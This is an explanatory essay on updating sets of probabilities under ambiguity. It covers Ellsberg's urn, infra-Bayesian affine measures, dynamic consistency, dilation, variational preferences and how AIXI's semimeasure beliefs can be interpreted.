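The obvious method is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set and keep all the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the standard assumption. Economists call it full Bayesian updating, and *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* gives axioms for it.

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. The chance of drawing black, x, can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of drawing yellow is 2/3 − x. Someone draws a ball and tells you whether it is yellow. If it is, you win a prize worth 1. Otherwise, you bet on red or black and win the same prize if you are right.

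Before the draw, the plan to bet on black has a 2/3 probability of winning whatever x is, because it wins if the ball is black or yellow. The plan to bet on red has a 1 − x probability of winning, which could be as low as 1/3. The maximin rule therefore selects black.

Now suppose you learn that the ball is not yellow. Conditioning gives these results for three members of the set:

| x | Chance of "not yellow" | Red, given "not yellow" | Black, given "not yellow" |
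|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The lower expectation of betting on red is now 1/3, and that of betting on black is 0, so you switch to red. But switching to red after "not yellow" was one of the plans you compared at the start, and it guaranteed only half as much as the plan you chose. If you had foreseen the switch, you would have paid up to 1/3 to prevent it.

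An agent is dynamically consistent if it never has a reason to depart from the plan it chose in advance. Conditioning each member breaks this because it discards information that the plan relied on. Under the member with x = 0, a bet on black is worthless, but yellow has a 2/3 chance, so the prize on yellow makes up for the loss. Conditioning on "not yellow" removes this compensation but leaves the loss. It also rescales each member by a different amount, so the result no longer records that the member with x = 0 gave "not yellow" a probability of only 1/3.

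### Affine measures

Infra-Bayesianism keeps this information by making each member of the set a pair (m, b), called an affine measure. The first part, m, gives every outcome a nonnegative weight, like a probability distribution, but the weights don't have to sum to one. The second part, b, is an amount of utility that the agent gets for certain. The value of an option f under the pair is

m(f) + b = Σ m(ω) × f(ω) + b,

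where ω runs over the outcomes. An ordinary distribution p is the pair (p, 0). As before, the agent judges an option by its lowest value under any member of the set.

To update on an event, we do the following to each pair:

1. Keep the weights that m gives to outcomes inside the event, without rescaling them.
2. Multiply each weight outside the event by the utility the agent would have received there, and add the total to b.

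In the urn, every yellow ball would have earned 1, so each member's weight on yellow moves into b:

| x | Weight on red | Weight on black | b | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The lowest values are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, the same as before the draw. Let g be the utility outside the event. The value of f under an updated pair equals the value, under the original pair, of getting f inside the event and g outside it. This holds for every member of the set, so it also holds for the minimum, which is why the options keep their ranking.

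The agent must keep b as well as the sizes of the weights. If we set b to 0 in the table, betting on black is worth x, which can be 0, while betting on red is worth 1/3, so the agent would again switch to red.

The right update therefore depends on the prize for yellow. If yellow pays nothing, b is 0 for every member, and betting on red is best both before and after the draw. For a prize of g between 0 and 1, black guarantees 2g/3 and red guarantees 1/3, so black is the better bet when g is above 1/2. The best bet thus depends on a prize you can no longer win, even though you learn the same thing about the ball and have the same bets available in each case.

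### What the agent would have done otherwise

In the urn example, the utility outside the event was fixed in advance. When an agent interacts with an environment, that utility usually depends on the agent's policy.

Suppose a machine shows a green or a red light with equal probability, and the agent then presses A or B. The agent's set contains two environments, M and N, and all their mixtures. In M, the agent receives a reward of 1 for pressing A after green or B after red, and 0 otherwise. In N, it receives 1 for pressing B after green, 0 for pressing A after green, and 0.5 for pressing either button after red.

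| After green | After red | In M | In N | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| A | B | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A | A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | A | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best policy is to press B whatever colour the light is. Suppose the light is green. M and N both gave green a probability of 1/2, so the observation doesn't favour either. If we condition each environment separately, A yields 1 in M and 0 in N, while B yields 0 in M and 1 in N. Both buttons have a lower expectation of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer B, which it had planned to press.

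The update with b breaks the tie. The agent would have pressed B after red, which contributes 0.5 in M and 0.25 in N. Pressing A now is worth 1 in M but only 0.25 in N, while pressing B is worth 0.5 in M and 0.75 in N. Pressing B therefore guarantees 0.5, compared with 0.25 for pressing A.

If the agent would have pressed A after red, b is 0 in M and still 0.25 in N. Pressing B after green then guarantees 0, and pressing A guarantees 0.25. The best response to green has changed because of what the agent would have done after red. To update correctly, the agent has to remember or work out its policy for histories that didn't happen.

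### Why this is invisible with one distribution

A Bayesian can ignore all of this because b is then a single number, and adding the same number to the value of every option doesn't change their ranking.

We can see this more exactly by normalising the update, so that getting 0 throughout the event is worth 0 and getting 1 throughout it is worth 1. Let V(f) be the lower expectation, before the update, of getting f inside the event and g outside it. The normalised value is

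[V(f) − V(0)] / [V(1) − V(0)].

With a single distribution, the outside utility adds the same amount to V(f), V(0) and V(1), so it cancels in both differences. The numerator is then the expected utility of f from inside the event, the denominator is the probability of the event, and the formula is Bayes' rule. For example, let red have probability 1/3, black 1/2 and yellow 1/6. With a prize of 1 on yellow, V is 1/2 for betting on red, 2/3 for betting on black, 1/6 for getting nothing and 1 for getting 1. The normalised values for red and black are 0.4 and 0.6, the same as without the prize.

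With a set, the minimum in V(f) may come from one member and the minimum in V(0) from another, so the outside utility doesn't cancel. With the prize of 1 on yellow, V(0) is 0 and V(1) is 1, so normalising leaves the urn values at 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black. Without the prize, V(1) falls to 1/3, and the normalised values become 1 for red and 0 for black.

We can think of the denominator as the amount at stake inside the event. If it is 0, normalising fails, much as Bayes' rule fails for an event of probability zero. This can happen even when most members give the event positive probability. Suppose we update on "black" when red and yellow pay nothing. The member with x = 0 gives the agent an expected payoff of 0 however well it does on black, so V(0) and V(1) are both 0. If red and yellow each pay 1 instead, V(0) is 1/3 and V(1) is 1, so the same update works.

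### Valuing the excluded outcomes at 0 or at 1

It would be simpler to use the same outside utility for every problem. If utilities run from 0 to 1, the natural candidates are 0 and 1. Suppose one member of a set gives an event probability 0.2 and another gives it 0.8, and an option has an expected utility of 0.5 under each, conditional on the event.

| Outside utility | Value under the member that gave 0.2 | Value under the member that gave 0.8 |
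|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6 |

With an outside utility of 0, the worst case comes from the member that predicted the event badly. This is the opposite of what we want if the agent is to learn from its observations. With an outside utility of 1, the poor predictor gets a large b, which makes it less likely to be the worst case, and the better predictor determines the value.

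*When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (Caprio, Chau and Muandet, 2025) lists three classical rules for updating a credal set: Dempster's rule, the geometric rule and the generalised Bayes rule, which conditions each member of the set. For bets that pay 1 or 0, updating with an outside utility of 1 gives the same lower values as Dempster's rule, and updating with an outside utility of 0 gives the same lower values as the geometric rule.

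The general method comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993). They worked with preferences instead of pairs (m, b). To compare two options after an event, we assign both the same outcome outside the event and check which one the agent preferred beforehand. They also studied a maximum likelihood rule for sets of distributions, which keeps only the distributions that gave the event the highest probability and conditions them on the event. In the urn, only the distribution with x = 2/3 remains after "not yellow", giving probabilities of 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black. This matches the update with an outside utility of 1. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that the maximum likelihood rule agrees with their rule for non-additive probabilities whenever both theories describe the same agent.

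Neither fixed rule keeps the agent to its plan in every version of the urn problem:

| Prize on yellow | Best plan | Condition every member | Maximum likelihood | Use the actual prize in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Red | Red | Black | Red |
| 1 | Black | Red | Black | Black |

No better fixed rule exists. If the updated credal set depends only on the original set and the event, it is the same in both rows, so the strict ranking of red and black can't change between them, even though the best plan changes.

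Dynamic consistency therefore requires using the agent's actual utility outside the event. (An outside utility of 1 has a different role when the agent updates on its own policy instead of an observation.)

### What to give up

Dynamic consistency conflicts here with consequentialism, which to economists means that a choice after an event should depend only on what can still happen. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, note that models of ambiguity aversion generally have to give up one of the two principles. They had people choose before and after a signal in a variant of the three-colour urn. Most people who were neutral towards ambiguity satisfied both principles and behaved like Bayesians, while most of those who were averse to it violated at least one. The experiment shows that the conflict occurs in practice,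 but not which principle people ought to drop.

Restricting the sets is one way to keep both principles. Epstein and Schneider's rectangular sets contain every combination of their members' one-step probabilities, so conditioning each member never gives you a reason to change a plan. In the urn, the first step is whether the ball is yellow, and the second is whether it is red or black. "Not yellow" has a probability between 1/3 and 1, and given "not yellow", black has a probability between 0 and 2/3. A rectangular set has to include the combination in which "not yellow" is certain and black is impossible, which makes red certain even though you know that only a third of the balls are red.

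With this larger set and a prize on yellow, planning to bet on red guarantees 1/3, while planning to bet on black guarantees nothing, so you choose red at the start and stick to it. But you lose the usual preference for "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", which was part of the reason for using a set. Whether the original set is already rectangular depends on what you learn first. It is if you first learn whether the ball is red, since red has probability 1/3 in every member and the rest can be divided in any way.

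Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, allow any set of priors and give up consequentialism. They apply Bayes' rule to only some of the priors, selected based on the agent's preferences, the event and the choice problem. They describe their rules as the first for any model of preferences to reconcile Ellsberg's pattern with dynamic consistency for all non-null events, which are roughly the events that matter to the agent's choices.

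In the urn with a prize on yellow, it is enough to drop every prior with x below 1/6. Conditioning the remaining priors gives both bets a lower expectation of 1/3, so betting on black is still a best choice. If yellow pays nothing, no prior needs to be dropped. The result is always a set of ordinary distributions, which is easier to interpret than a set of pairs. However, a prior can be excluded because of the payoffs even if the evidence doesn't count against it. With affine measures, every member stays in the set and the payoffs enter through b. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* also selects an update for each problem, and extends this approach to other decision rules, including the smooth ambiguity model and minimax regret.

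### Dilation

Conditioning each member of the set can also make a precise belief imprecise. In an example by Roger White, a friend picks a proposition X that you know nothing about. He writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side, then paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. He tosses it, and it lands with "X" on top.

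Before the toss, heads had probability 1/2 under every member of your set. The label "X" is on the heads side if X is true and on the tails side if X is false. So once you see "X", a member that gave X probability p gives heads probability p. Since p can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the probability of heads. If you see "not X", the probability of heads is 1 − p, which has the same range. This widening is called dilation.

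White considers it a serious problem because the message on the coin seems irrelevant to how the coin landed. He also argues that it violates the reflection principle. You know that your belief about heads will range from 0 to 1 whatever you see, so under this principle it should already have that range.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several answers. The message is irrelevant to heads only if X has probability 1/2. For someone who is nearly sure of X, seeing "X" on top is excellent evidence for heads, and your set includes distributions on which X is nearly certain. Each member of the set also satisfies reflection. A member that gives X probability 0.9 moves to 0.9 for heads after "X" and to 0.1 after "not X", which average to 0.5. The two possible messages lead to the same interval for heads but to different sets of distributions. Hart and Titelbaum add that learning a statement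 of the form "heads if and only if X" has unintuitive effects even with precise probabilities.

These answers explain why the interval widens, but the widening still affects choices. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays 1 on heads and a sure 0.4. Before you look at the coin, the bet is worth 0.5. If you condition each probability in the set, the bet's lower expectation falls to 0 whichever message you see, so you take the 0.4. You would therefore pay up to 0.1 beforehand not to look.

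Updating with b removes this problem. Suppose you plan to keep the bet whichever message you see, and you see "X". The weight on heads is p/2. You would also have won the bet if the coin had landed heads with "not X" on top, which adds (1 − p)/2 to b. A lower p reduces the first term and increases the second by the same amount, so keeping the bet is worth 1/2 for every p. Taking the sure payment is worth 0.2 + (1 − p)/2, because the total weight of seeing "X" is 1/2. This can be as low as 0.2, so you keep the bet.

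I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, roughly, free information has positive expected value for a Bayesian. Dilation undermines this result for an agent that conditions each member of its set, although Bradley and Steele argue that part of it survives. An agent that updates with b can't lose by making an observation, provided that observing has no other effects, because it can choose among policies that include all those that ignore the observation, and it will later follow the one it judged best.

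### Elga's argument for sharp credences

Adam Elga's example of two bets on one coin raises a different difficulty, because the agent learns nothing between the bets. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Accepting both guarantees a gain of 5, but Elga argued that every decision rule for imprecise probabilities must permit the agent to refuse both. He concluded that rational agents must have sharp credences.

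An agent with a sharp credence should not reject both bets. If heads has probability p, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 0.6. Bet B's is 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4. Every p meets at least one of these conditions.

Jake Chandler replied, as did Sahlin and Weirich, that some rules for imprecise probabilities also forbid refusing both bets, and Elga accepted this in an erratum. One such rule is maximin over whole plans. An agent following it has no reason to change course between the bets, because once it has accepted A, accepting B brings the total to 5 in either case, while refusing B leaves it exposed to a loss of 10. This reply depends on the agent knowing about both bets in advance. If B comes as a surprise, a maximin agent will already have refused A and will then refuse B as well.

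Bradley and Steele defend rules that permit refusing both bets without requiring it, and point out that the rule favoured by Chandler and by Sahlin and Weirich has counterintuitive results in other problems. Sarah Moss compares the case to a moral dilemma, where we should expect conflicting intuitions about what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a successful version of Elga's argument would count against the decision rules, not against set-valued beliefs. If it did count against set-valued beliefs, the same reasoning would prove that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong. Separating beliefs from decision rules is harder to accept for an agent whose beliefs exist mainly to guide its actions, so the reply from whole plans is more useful here.

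### Sunk costs and the meaning of belief

Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's pattern as a misplaced habit of suspicion. They also object to treating it as rational, arguing that over time it leads to an aversion to information or a sensitivity to sunk costs, and that the theory lacks a useful notion of updating.

The objection about information is right for an agent that conditions each member of the set, as White's coin illustrates, but it doesn't apply to an agent that updates with b. That agent faces the objection about sunk costs. In the urn example, a prize on yellow still affects its bet after it learns that the ball isn't yellow.

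However, the lost prize differs from an ordinary sunk cost. Money already spent lowers the value of every option by the same amount under every member of the set, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. The prize on yellow matters because the members disagree about how likely the agent was to win it. The chance was 2/3 under x = 0 and zero under x = 2/3.

But suppose a stranger who was never promised anything for yellow arrives after the announcement with the same set of probabilities as you. Oddly, the stranger bets on red and you bet on black, although you both know the same things about the ball. One might ask why you should keep following a plan you made when yellow was still possible.

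A Bayesian faces a similar question about why its present beliefs should follow from an earlier prior. In both cases, the answer depends on what the agent wants from its update. If the agent wants to secure the guarantee it calculated at the start, it has to keep track of b. If it has since discovered a mistake in its original reasoning, it may do better to start again from a new set. But learning that the ball isn't yellow doesn't reveal such a mistake, because the plan already covered that case.

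The objection about updating is the hardest to answer. After an ordinary Bayesian update, anyone can combine the new probabilities with a different utility function. An updated set of affine measures doesn't allow this, because b already contains utility from outcomes that didn't happen. An agent whose utility function changed would have to return to the original set and recalculate b.

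## Beliefs that include values

A set of affine measures mixes what an agent believes with what it values. This never affects the choices of an agent with a single probability distribution, but with a set of measures it can lead to choices that no prior or credal set would produce.

### Probability times utility

Suppose you have a 25% chance of falling ill next year, and money is worth three times as much to you if you are ill. Under an insurance contract, you receive $60 if you fall ill and pay $40 if you don't. If we count a dollar in good health as 1, the contract is worth

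0.25 × 3 × 60 − 0.75 × 1 × 40 = 15,

so you accept it. Someone else thinks that they are as likely to fall ill as not, and values money equally in sickness and in health. For them the contract is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10, so they accept it too. The two of you would agree about every contract of this kind, because the other person's values are always two thirds of yours.

Expected utility depends only on the product of each state's probability and the utility of what happens there. If we multiply the probability of a state by c and divide all the utilities in that state by c, no choice changes. Rescaling the probabilities so that they sum to one again doesn't change any choice either. Economists call utilities that vary with the state state-dependent. *Shape of Incomplete Preferences* cites economic models by Karni and Drèze that use them, and a discussion by Schervish, Seidenfeld and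 Kadane.

The usual way to determine the probabilities is to assume that some prize has the same value in every state, but the result can depend on which prize you choose. Suppose a dollar will buy either 100 or 150 yen next year, and you are indifferent between receiving $1 only in the first case and receiving $1 only in the second. If a dollar has the same value in both cases, you must give each case probability 0.5. But you are also indifferent between receiving 100 yen only in the first case and 150 yen only in the second, since these are the same payments. If a yen has the same value in both cases, your probabilities must be 0.6 and 0.4.

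The product of probability and utility is also easier to work with when preferences are incomplete, meaning that the agent can't rank every pair of options. *Shape of Incomplete Preferences* drops completeness and state-independence from a standard set of axioms for expected utility. The remaining axioms lead to a set of probability distributions, each paired with a state-dependent utility function. Such a set is typically convex, but a set of distributions paired with state-independent utility functions typically isn't.

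To see why, take two such pairs. The first gives state 1 probability 0.8 and values an apple at 1 and a banana at 0. The second gives state 1 probability 0.2 and values an apple at 0 and a banana at 1. If we average the products of probability and utility, we get:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Banana | 0.1 | 0.4 |

An apple is now better than a banana in state 1 and worse in state 2, so no ordinary utility function fits, although each of the original pairs had one. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, first represent an agent's preferences by a set of expected utilities. They need two more axioms to separate these into probabilities and utilities, and the utilities are still only almost state-independent.

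### Probability as a degree of caring

Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* compares several interpretations of a probability distribution over possible worlds. In one, some worlds are more real than others, and a world's probability measures how real it is. In another, all possible worlds are real, and a world's probability is how much the agent cares about it. The second is possible because decision theory uses probabilities only by multiplying them by utilities.

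One difficulty with degrees of reality is that, before observing anything, we have no information about what determines them. Degrees of caring may be just as arbitrary, but values can be arbitrary without being mistaken. The forum post *what does probability really mean* says that many people seem to prefer the caring interpretation, though its author has reservations. *Probabilities are not the right concept* begins with the more everyday puzzle that a 10% chance of rain tomorrow doesn't refer to any tangible fact about the world.

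We don't have to choose between these interpretations to find a prior that matches the agent's choices. Suppose the agent gives environment e probability p(e) and cares about what happens there to degree c(e). It then chooses like an ordinary Bayesian with the prior

q(e) = c(e) × p(e) / Σ c(e′) × p(e′),

where the sum runs over all environments e′.

Updating q on an observation gives the same result as updating p, weighting each environment by how much the agent cares about it, and rescaling. Suppose p gives two environments probability 1/2 each and the agent cares three times as much about the first, so q is 3/4 and 1/4. The agent then sees a green light, which has probability 1/3 in the first environment and 2/3 in the second. Updating q gives 0.6 and 0.4. Updating p gives 1/3 and 2/3, and multiplying the first by 3 and rescaling gives 0.6 and 0.4 again. The only information we can't recover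 from q is the probability of an environment the agent doesn't care about, because q gives it weight zero.

A single affine measure (m, b) also corresponds to a prior. The total mass of m is how much the outcome still matters, and b is the utility the agent has already secured. If the mass is 0.4, b is 0.5 and utilities run from 0 to 1, the agent ends up with a utility between 0.5 and 0.9. It chooses like a Bayesian whose prior is m divided by 0.4, because neither adding b nor dividing m by 0.4 changes how the options rank.

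In a set, the mass and b can differ between members, so they no longer cancel.

### Infradistributions as functions

Infra-Bayesian writers call a normalised set of affine measures an infradistribution. We can also describe it as a function E that takes an option f and returns its lowest value under any member of the set. This function has four properties:

- It is monotone. If f pays at least as much as g in every outcome, E(f) is at least E(g), since no outcome has a negative weight.
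- It is concave. A half-and-half mixture of f and g is worth at least the average of E(f) and E(g), because one option can cover the other's bad case.
- It is Lipschitz, which means that a small change in payoffs can't cause a huge change in value. If two options never differ by more than d, their values differ by at most L × d for some fixed number L. The largest mass in the set can serve as L.
- It is normalised, so that getting 0 everywhere is worth 0 and getting 1 everywhere is worth 1.

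Conversely, any function with these properties comes from a set of affine measures. (If there are infinitely many outcomes, a further technical condition may be necessary.) The reason is geometric. The graph of a concave function lies below its tangent lines, and at each point the function equals the lowest of them. Here each affine measure is one of those lines, with m as its slope and b as its height at zero. For a given m, the smallest b that keeps the line above the graph is

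b(m) = max over f of [ E(f) − m(f) ].

We can use E to see how close an infradistribution is to an ordinary belief. If E is linear, so that a mixture is always worth the average of its parts, the infradistribution is a single probability distribution. If E isn't linear, we can check how it responds to scaling all payoffs by a positive number a and to adding a constant k. The last column of this table describes the members that matter, which are those whose b can't be lowered without leaving the set.

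| What E respects | Equation | Members (m, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling and constants | E(af + k) = aE(f) + k | Mass 1, b = 0 |
| Constants | E(f + k) = E(f) + k | Mass 1, b can vary |
| Scaling | E(af) = aE(f) | Mass can vary, b = 0 |
| Scaling of losses from 1 | 1 − E(1 − af) = a[1 − E(1 − f)] | Mass + b = 1 |

The first row is the crisp case, a credal set. Any two of the other three rows together imply the first. For example, if b is 0 and the mass plus b is 1, the mass must be 1. An infradistribution that fits none of these rows has members that vary in both mass and b.

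Here is an example of the third row. A coin is about to land heads or tails. One member of the set puts mass 3 on tails, the other puts mass 1 on heads, and b is 0 for both. You have $0.50 and can bet any part of it on heads at even odds. If you bet x, the two members value your final wealth at 3 × (0.5 − x) and 0.5 + x. The smaller of these is highest at x = 0.25, where both are 0.75, so you bet half your money.

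An agent with a credal set would never strictly prefer such a partial bet. Each dollar it bets changes the lower expectation by the same amount, so betting everything or betting nothing is always at least as good. The caution behind the partial bet comes entirely from the belief, because utility here is linear in money. Normally we would attribute a partial bet to risk aversion, which is part of what the agent values.

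The size of the bet also depends on your wealth. If you had $1 instead of $0.50, you would bet $0.50 instead of $0.25. Adding a constant to your wealth therefore changes which bet is best, but doubling your wealth just doubles the bet.

### Raising the stakes

The second row of the table allows cases where constants make no difference but scaling does. Suppose the set has two members, (μ₁, 0) and (μ₂, 0.3), where μ₁ and μ₂ are ordinary probability distributions. Option f has an expected utility of 0.6 under μ₁ and 0.1 under μ₂, and option g has 0.3 under both.

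| | Value under (μ₁, 0) | Value under (μ₂, 0.3) | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.6 | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.40 |
| g | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.30 |
| f, utilities × 1.6 | 0.96 | 0.16 + 0.3 = 0.46 | 0.46 |
| g, utilities × 1.6 | 0.48 | 0.48 + 0.3 = 0.78 | 0.48 |

The agent prefers f at the original stakes and g when the stakes are 60% higher. If we multiply the utilities by a, g is worth 0.3a and f is worth the smaller of 0.6a and 0.1a + 0.3. The preference switches from f to g at a = 1.5 because the gap between them under μ₂ grows with a, and above that point it exceeds the secured 0.3.

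No prior over these outcomes can produce this pattern, because multiplying all utilities by 1.6 multiplies both expected utilities by 1.6. A credal set can't either, because its lower expectations scale the same way. We can match both choices if we use a different prior for each level of stakes, because a Bayesian who gives μ₁ probability w and μ₂ probability 1 − w prefers f when w is above 0.4 and g when w is below 0.4. With a credal set, the least favourable prior could depend on how the payoffs of different options compared, but not on their overall scale. Here the prior must depend on the scale too.

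This reversal makes sense if b came from an update. Suppose the agent has just seen a light that had probability 1/2 under both hypotheses. If it had seen the other light, it would have received 0 under the first hypothesis and 0.3 under the second. Updating on the light and normalising gives the members (μ₁, 0) and (μ₂, 0.3). If we raise only the stakes after this light, then before seeing the light the agent would value the plan to choose f at 0.23 and the plan to choose g at 0.24, so it would have planned to choose g.

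If we had changed the unit of utility instead, the utility after the other light would also have been multiplied by 1.6, making b 0.48. Option f would then be worth 0.64 and g 0.48, so the agent would still prefer f. An affine measure therefore depends on the unit of utility, unlike a probability distribution.

### Variational preferences

Economists arrived at the second row of the table independently. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterised agents that value an option f at

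V(f) = min over p of [ E_p(u(f)) + c(p) ].

Here u is the utility function, p ranges over all probability distributions, and c(p) is a number from 0 to infinity whose minimum over all p is 0. When nature chooses p, c(p) is added to the agent's expected utility. In the example of f and g, c(μ₁) = 0 and c(μ₂) = 0.3. The number c(p) is the b of an affine measure with mass 1.

The maximin rule is the special case in which c is 0 for distributions inside a credal set and infinite outside it. Maccheroni and colleagues also cover the multiplier preferences of Hansen and Sargent, which macroeconomists use for agents that distrust their model. In that case, c(p) is θ times the relative entropy of p, a standard measure of how far p is from the agent's best model. A larger θ means the agent has more confidence in the model.

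For example, let the model give heads probability 1/2, let θ be 1, and consider a bet that pays 1 on heads. Minimising over p gives

V = −ln( ½ × e⁻¹ + ½ × e⁰ ) ≈ 0.38,

and the worst case gives heads a probability of about 0.27. The agent therefore prefers this bet to a sure 0.3. If we double both payments, the worst case for heads falls to about 0.12. The bet is then worth about 0.57, which is less than the sure 0.6, so the agent prefers the sure payment. This is the same reversal as with f and g, but now with a smooth charge on every possible probability of heads.

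*The Structure of Variational Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) explains that the difference from maximin lies in a single axiom. Suppose we mix each of two options with a payment that is the same in every state. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom, the ranking of the two mixtures depends neither on the size of this payment nor on its share of the mixture. The variational axiom requires only that the ranking not depend on the size. In the example with f and g, suppose a lottery cancels the larger payments with probability 0.375, leaving the agent with nothing. This reduces them to their original expected size, since 0.625 × 1.6 = 1. The agent chooses g without the lottery and f with it, which the variational axiom allows and Gilboa and Schmeidler's does not.

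The charge function isn't always unique. If utilities run from 0 to 1, a charge of 1 or more on some p is at least as large as any option's value, so raising it further changes nothing. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that every variational preference has a smallest and a largest charge function. They interpret the smallest as the agent's attitude to uncertainty and the largest as the uncertainty the agent perceives. If the range of utilities is unbounded, the two functions are the same.

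General infradistributions go further than variational preferences because their members can also differ in mass. Economists have studied this kind of generalisation by looking at how wealth affects choice. *Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion* (Xue, 2012) describes agents that become more willing to take on uncertainty as they get richer, like the one that bets half its money on heads. Within this class, the agents whose willingness doesn't depend on their wealth are exactly the variational ones. *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Aversion* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2017) studies these effects for a broad class of preferences.

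### Should beliefs and values stay separate?

Many people would object that a state of mind with utility built into it isn't a belief. One practical reason to separate probabilities from values, according to *Bayesian Mindset*, is that we could then see which parts of a disagreement are about how the world is and which are about what people care about. Debates about the first part could then be impersonal and accountable. Someone who gives a 75% chance of rain is badly calibrated if it rains on only half of those days. But if the 75% includes caring three times as much about rainy days, we can't use the rain record to show that they are wrong.

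Another argument is that choices aren't the only evidence about what someone believes. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that descriptions of an agent can agree on all its preferences without being psychologically equivalent, and applies this to state-dependent utility among other theories. In the insurance example, one person expects to be ill with probability 0.25 and the other with probability 0.5, which seems to be a real difference even if they would sign all the same contracts. If so, being able to move a factor of c from utility to probability doesn't show that utility and probability are the same kind of thing.

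A credal set is correct if the true distribution is one of its members, but it is less obvious what fact could make the 0.3 attached to μ₂ right or wrong.

One answer is to read b as a reduction in what the belief guarantees. If all masses are 1, the definition of E as a minimum implies that

E_p(f) ≥ E(f) − b(p)

for every distribution p. Choosing f, which has a value of 0.40, therefore guarantees an expected utility of at least 0.40 if μ₁ is true and at least 0.10 if μ₂ is true. A credal set promises the full amount if the true distribution is a member and nothing otherwise. With b, membership comes in degrees, and the promise gets weaker as b grows. This gives the belief a meaning that someone else could check, but the promise is still in units of the agent's utility.

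We could also try to remove the values from the belief. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that every variational preference has a credal set that represents the uncertainty the agent perceives. The agent is sure of a ranking exactly when all members of the set agree on it. For the agent choosing between f and g, this is the set of all mixtures of μ₁ and μ₂. The set doesn't reproduce the agent's choices, even though it seems to describe only beliefs. Under maximin with this set, f is worth only 0.1 at the original stakes, so the agent would choose g at every level of stakes. To predict when the agent chooses f, we still need the 0.3.

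The strength of the objection depends on where b came from. An agent that gets b by updating can store its original credal set and its utility function separately, and calculate b whenever it has to act. Other people can then dispute the credal set without sharing the agent's values. If an agent instead starts with a b of 0.3, it has no earlier credal set to show them, and they can't tell how much of the 0.3 reflects evidence against μ₂ and how much reflects the agent's values.

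## Beliefs that stop predicting

A prior over environments gives a probability to every next observation, however long the history, but a prior made of computer programs may not, because some programs stop making predictions. This affects AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, whose prior gives each program that turns actions into observations a weight of 2^(−length in bits).

Suppose AIXI has pressed a button on the machine. Among the programs that fit its history so far, those that print "green" next have 0.7 of the weight, and those that print "red" have 0.2. The other 0.1 belongs to programs that have halted or will run forever without printing anything more. The probabilities of green and red are therefore 0.7 and 0.2, which add up to 0.9 rather than 1.

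We can't simply remove the silent programs, because no algorithm can tell in general whether a running program will ever print again. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of AIXI* that removing their contribution leaves a distribution that no program can compute, even as the limit of successive guesses.

AIXI's belief is therefore only a semimeasure, which we write as ν. The semimeasure loss after history h and action a is

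L(h, a) = ν(h) − Σₒ ν(hao).

If h has probability 0.5 and a tenth of the next observation's probability is missing, the loss is 0.05.

### Death or ignorance

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares two ways to interpret the loss. The more common one treats it as the probability that the history ends, which Wyeth, Hutter and others call the agent's death. Under this interpretation, we add a third outcome, "end", and give it the missing 0.1. Meulemans and colleagues call this the canonical completion. For whole histories, Wyeth and Hutter show that a semimeasure corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over finite and infinite histories, in which the probability of ending at a given point is the loss there. The belief is then precise, but the agent needs a utility for histories that end.

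Let green be worth 1, red 0.4 and ending d. Pressing the button is worth

0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × d = 0.78 + 0.1d.

(This is also the value under an affine measure with total mass 0.9 and a guaranteed utility of 0.1d.)

The other interpretation is that the light will still show some colour, but the silent programs give no evidence about which. The missing 0.1 could go to green, red, or partly to each, so green has a probability between 0.7 and 0.8. These completions form a credal set, which Wyeth and Hutter call the core of ν. It contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as ν does. In the worst completion, all the missing probability goes to red, and the press is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82.

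| Treatment of the missing 0.1 | Value of pressing |
|---|---|
| The history ends, d = 0 | 0.78 |
| The history ends, d = 0.4 | 0.82 |
| Worst completion | 0.82 |
| The history ends, d = 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Best completion | 0.88 |

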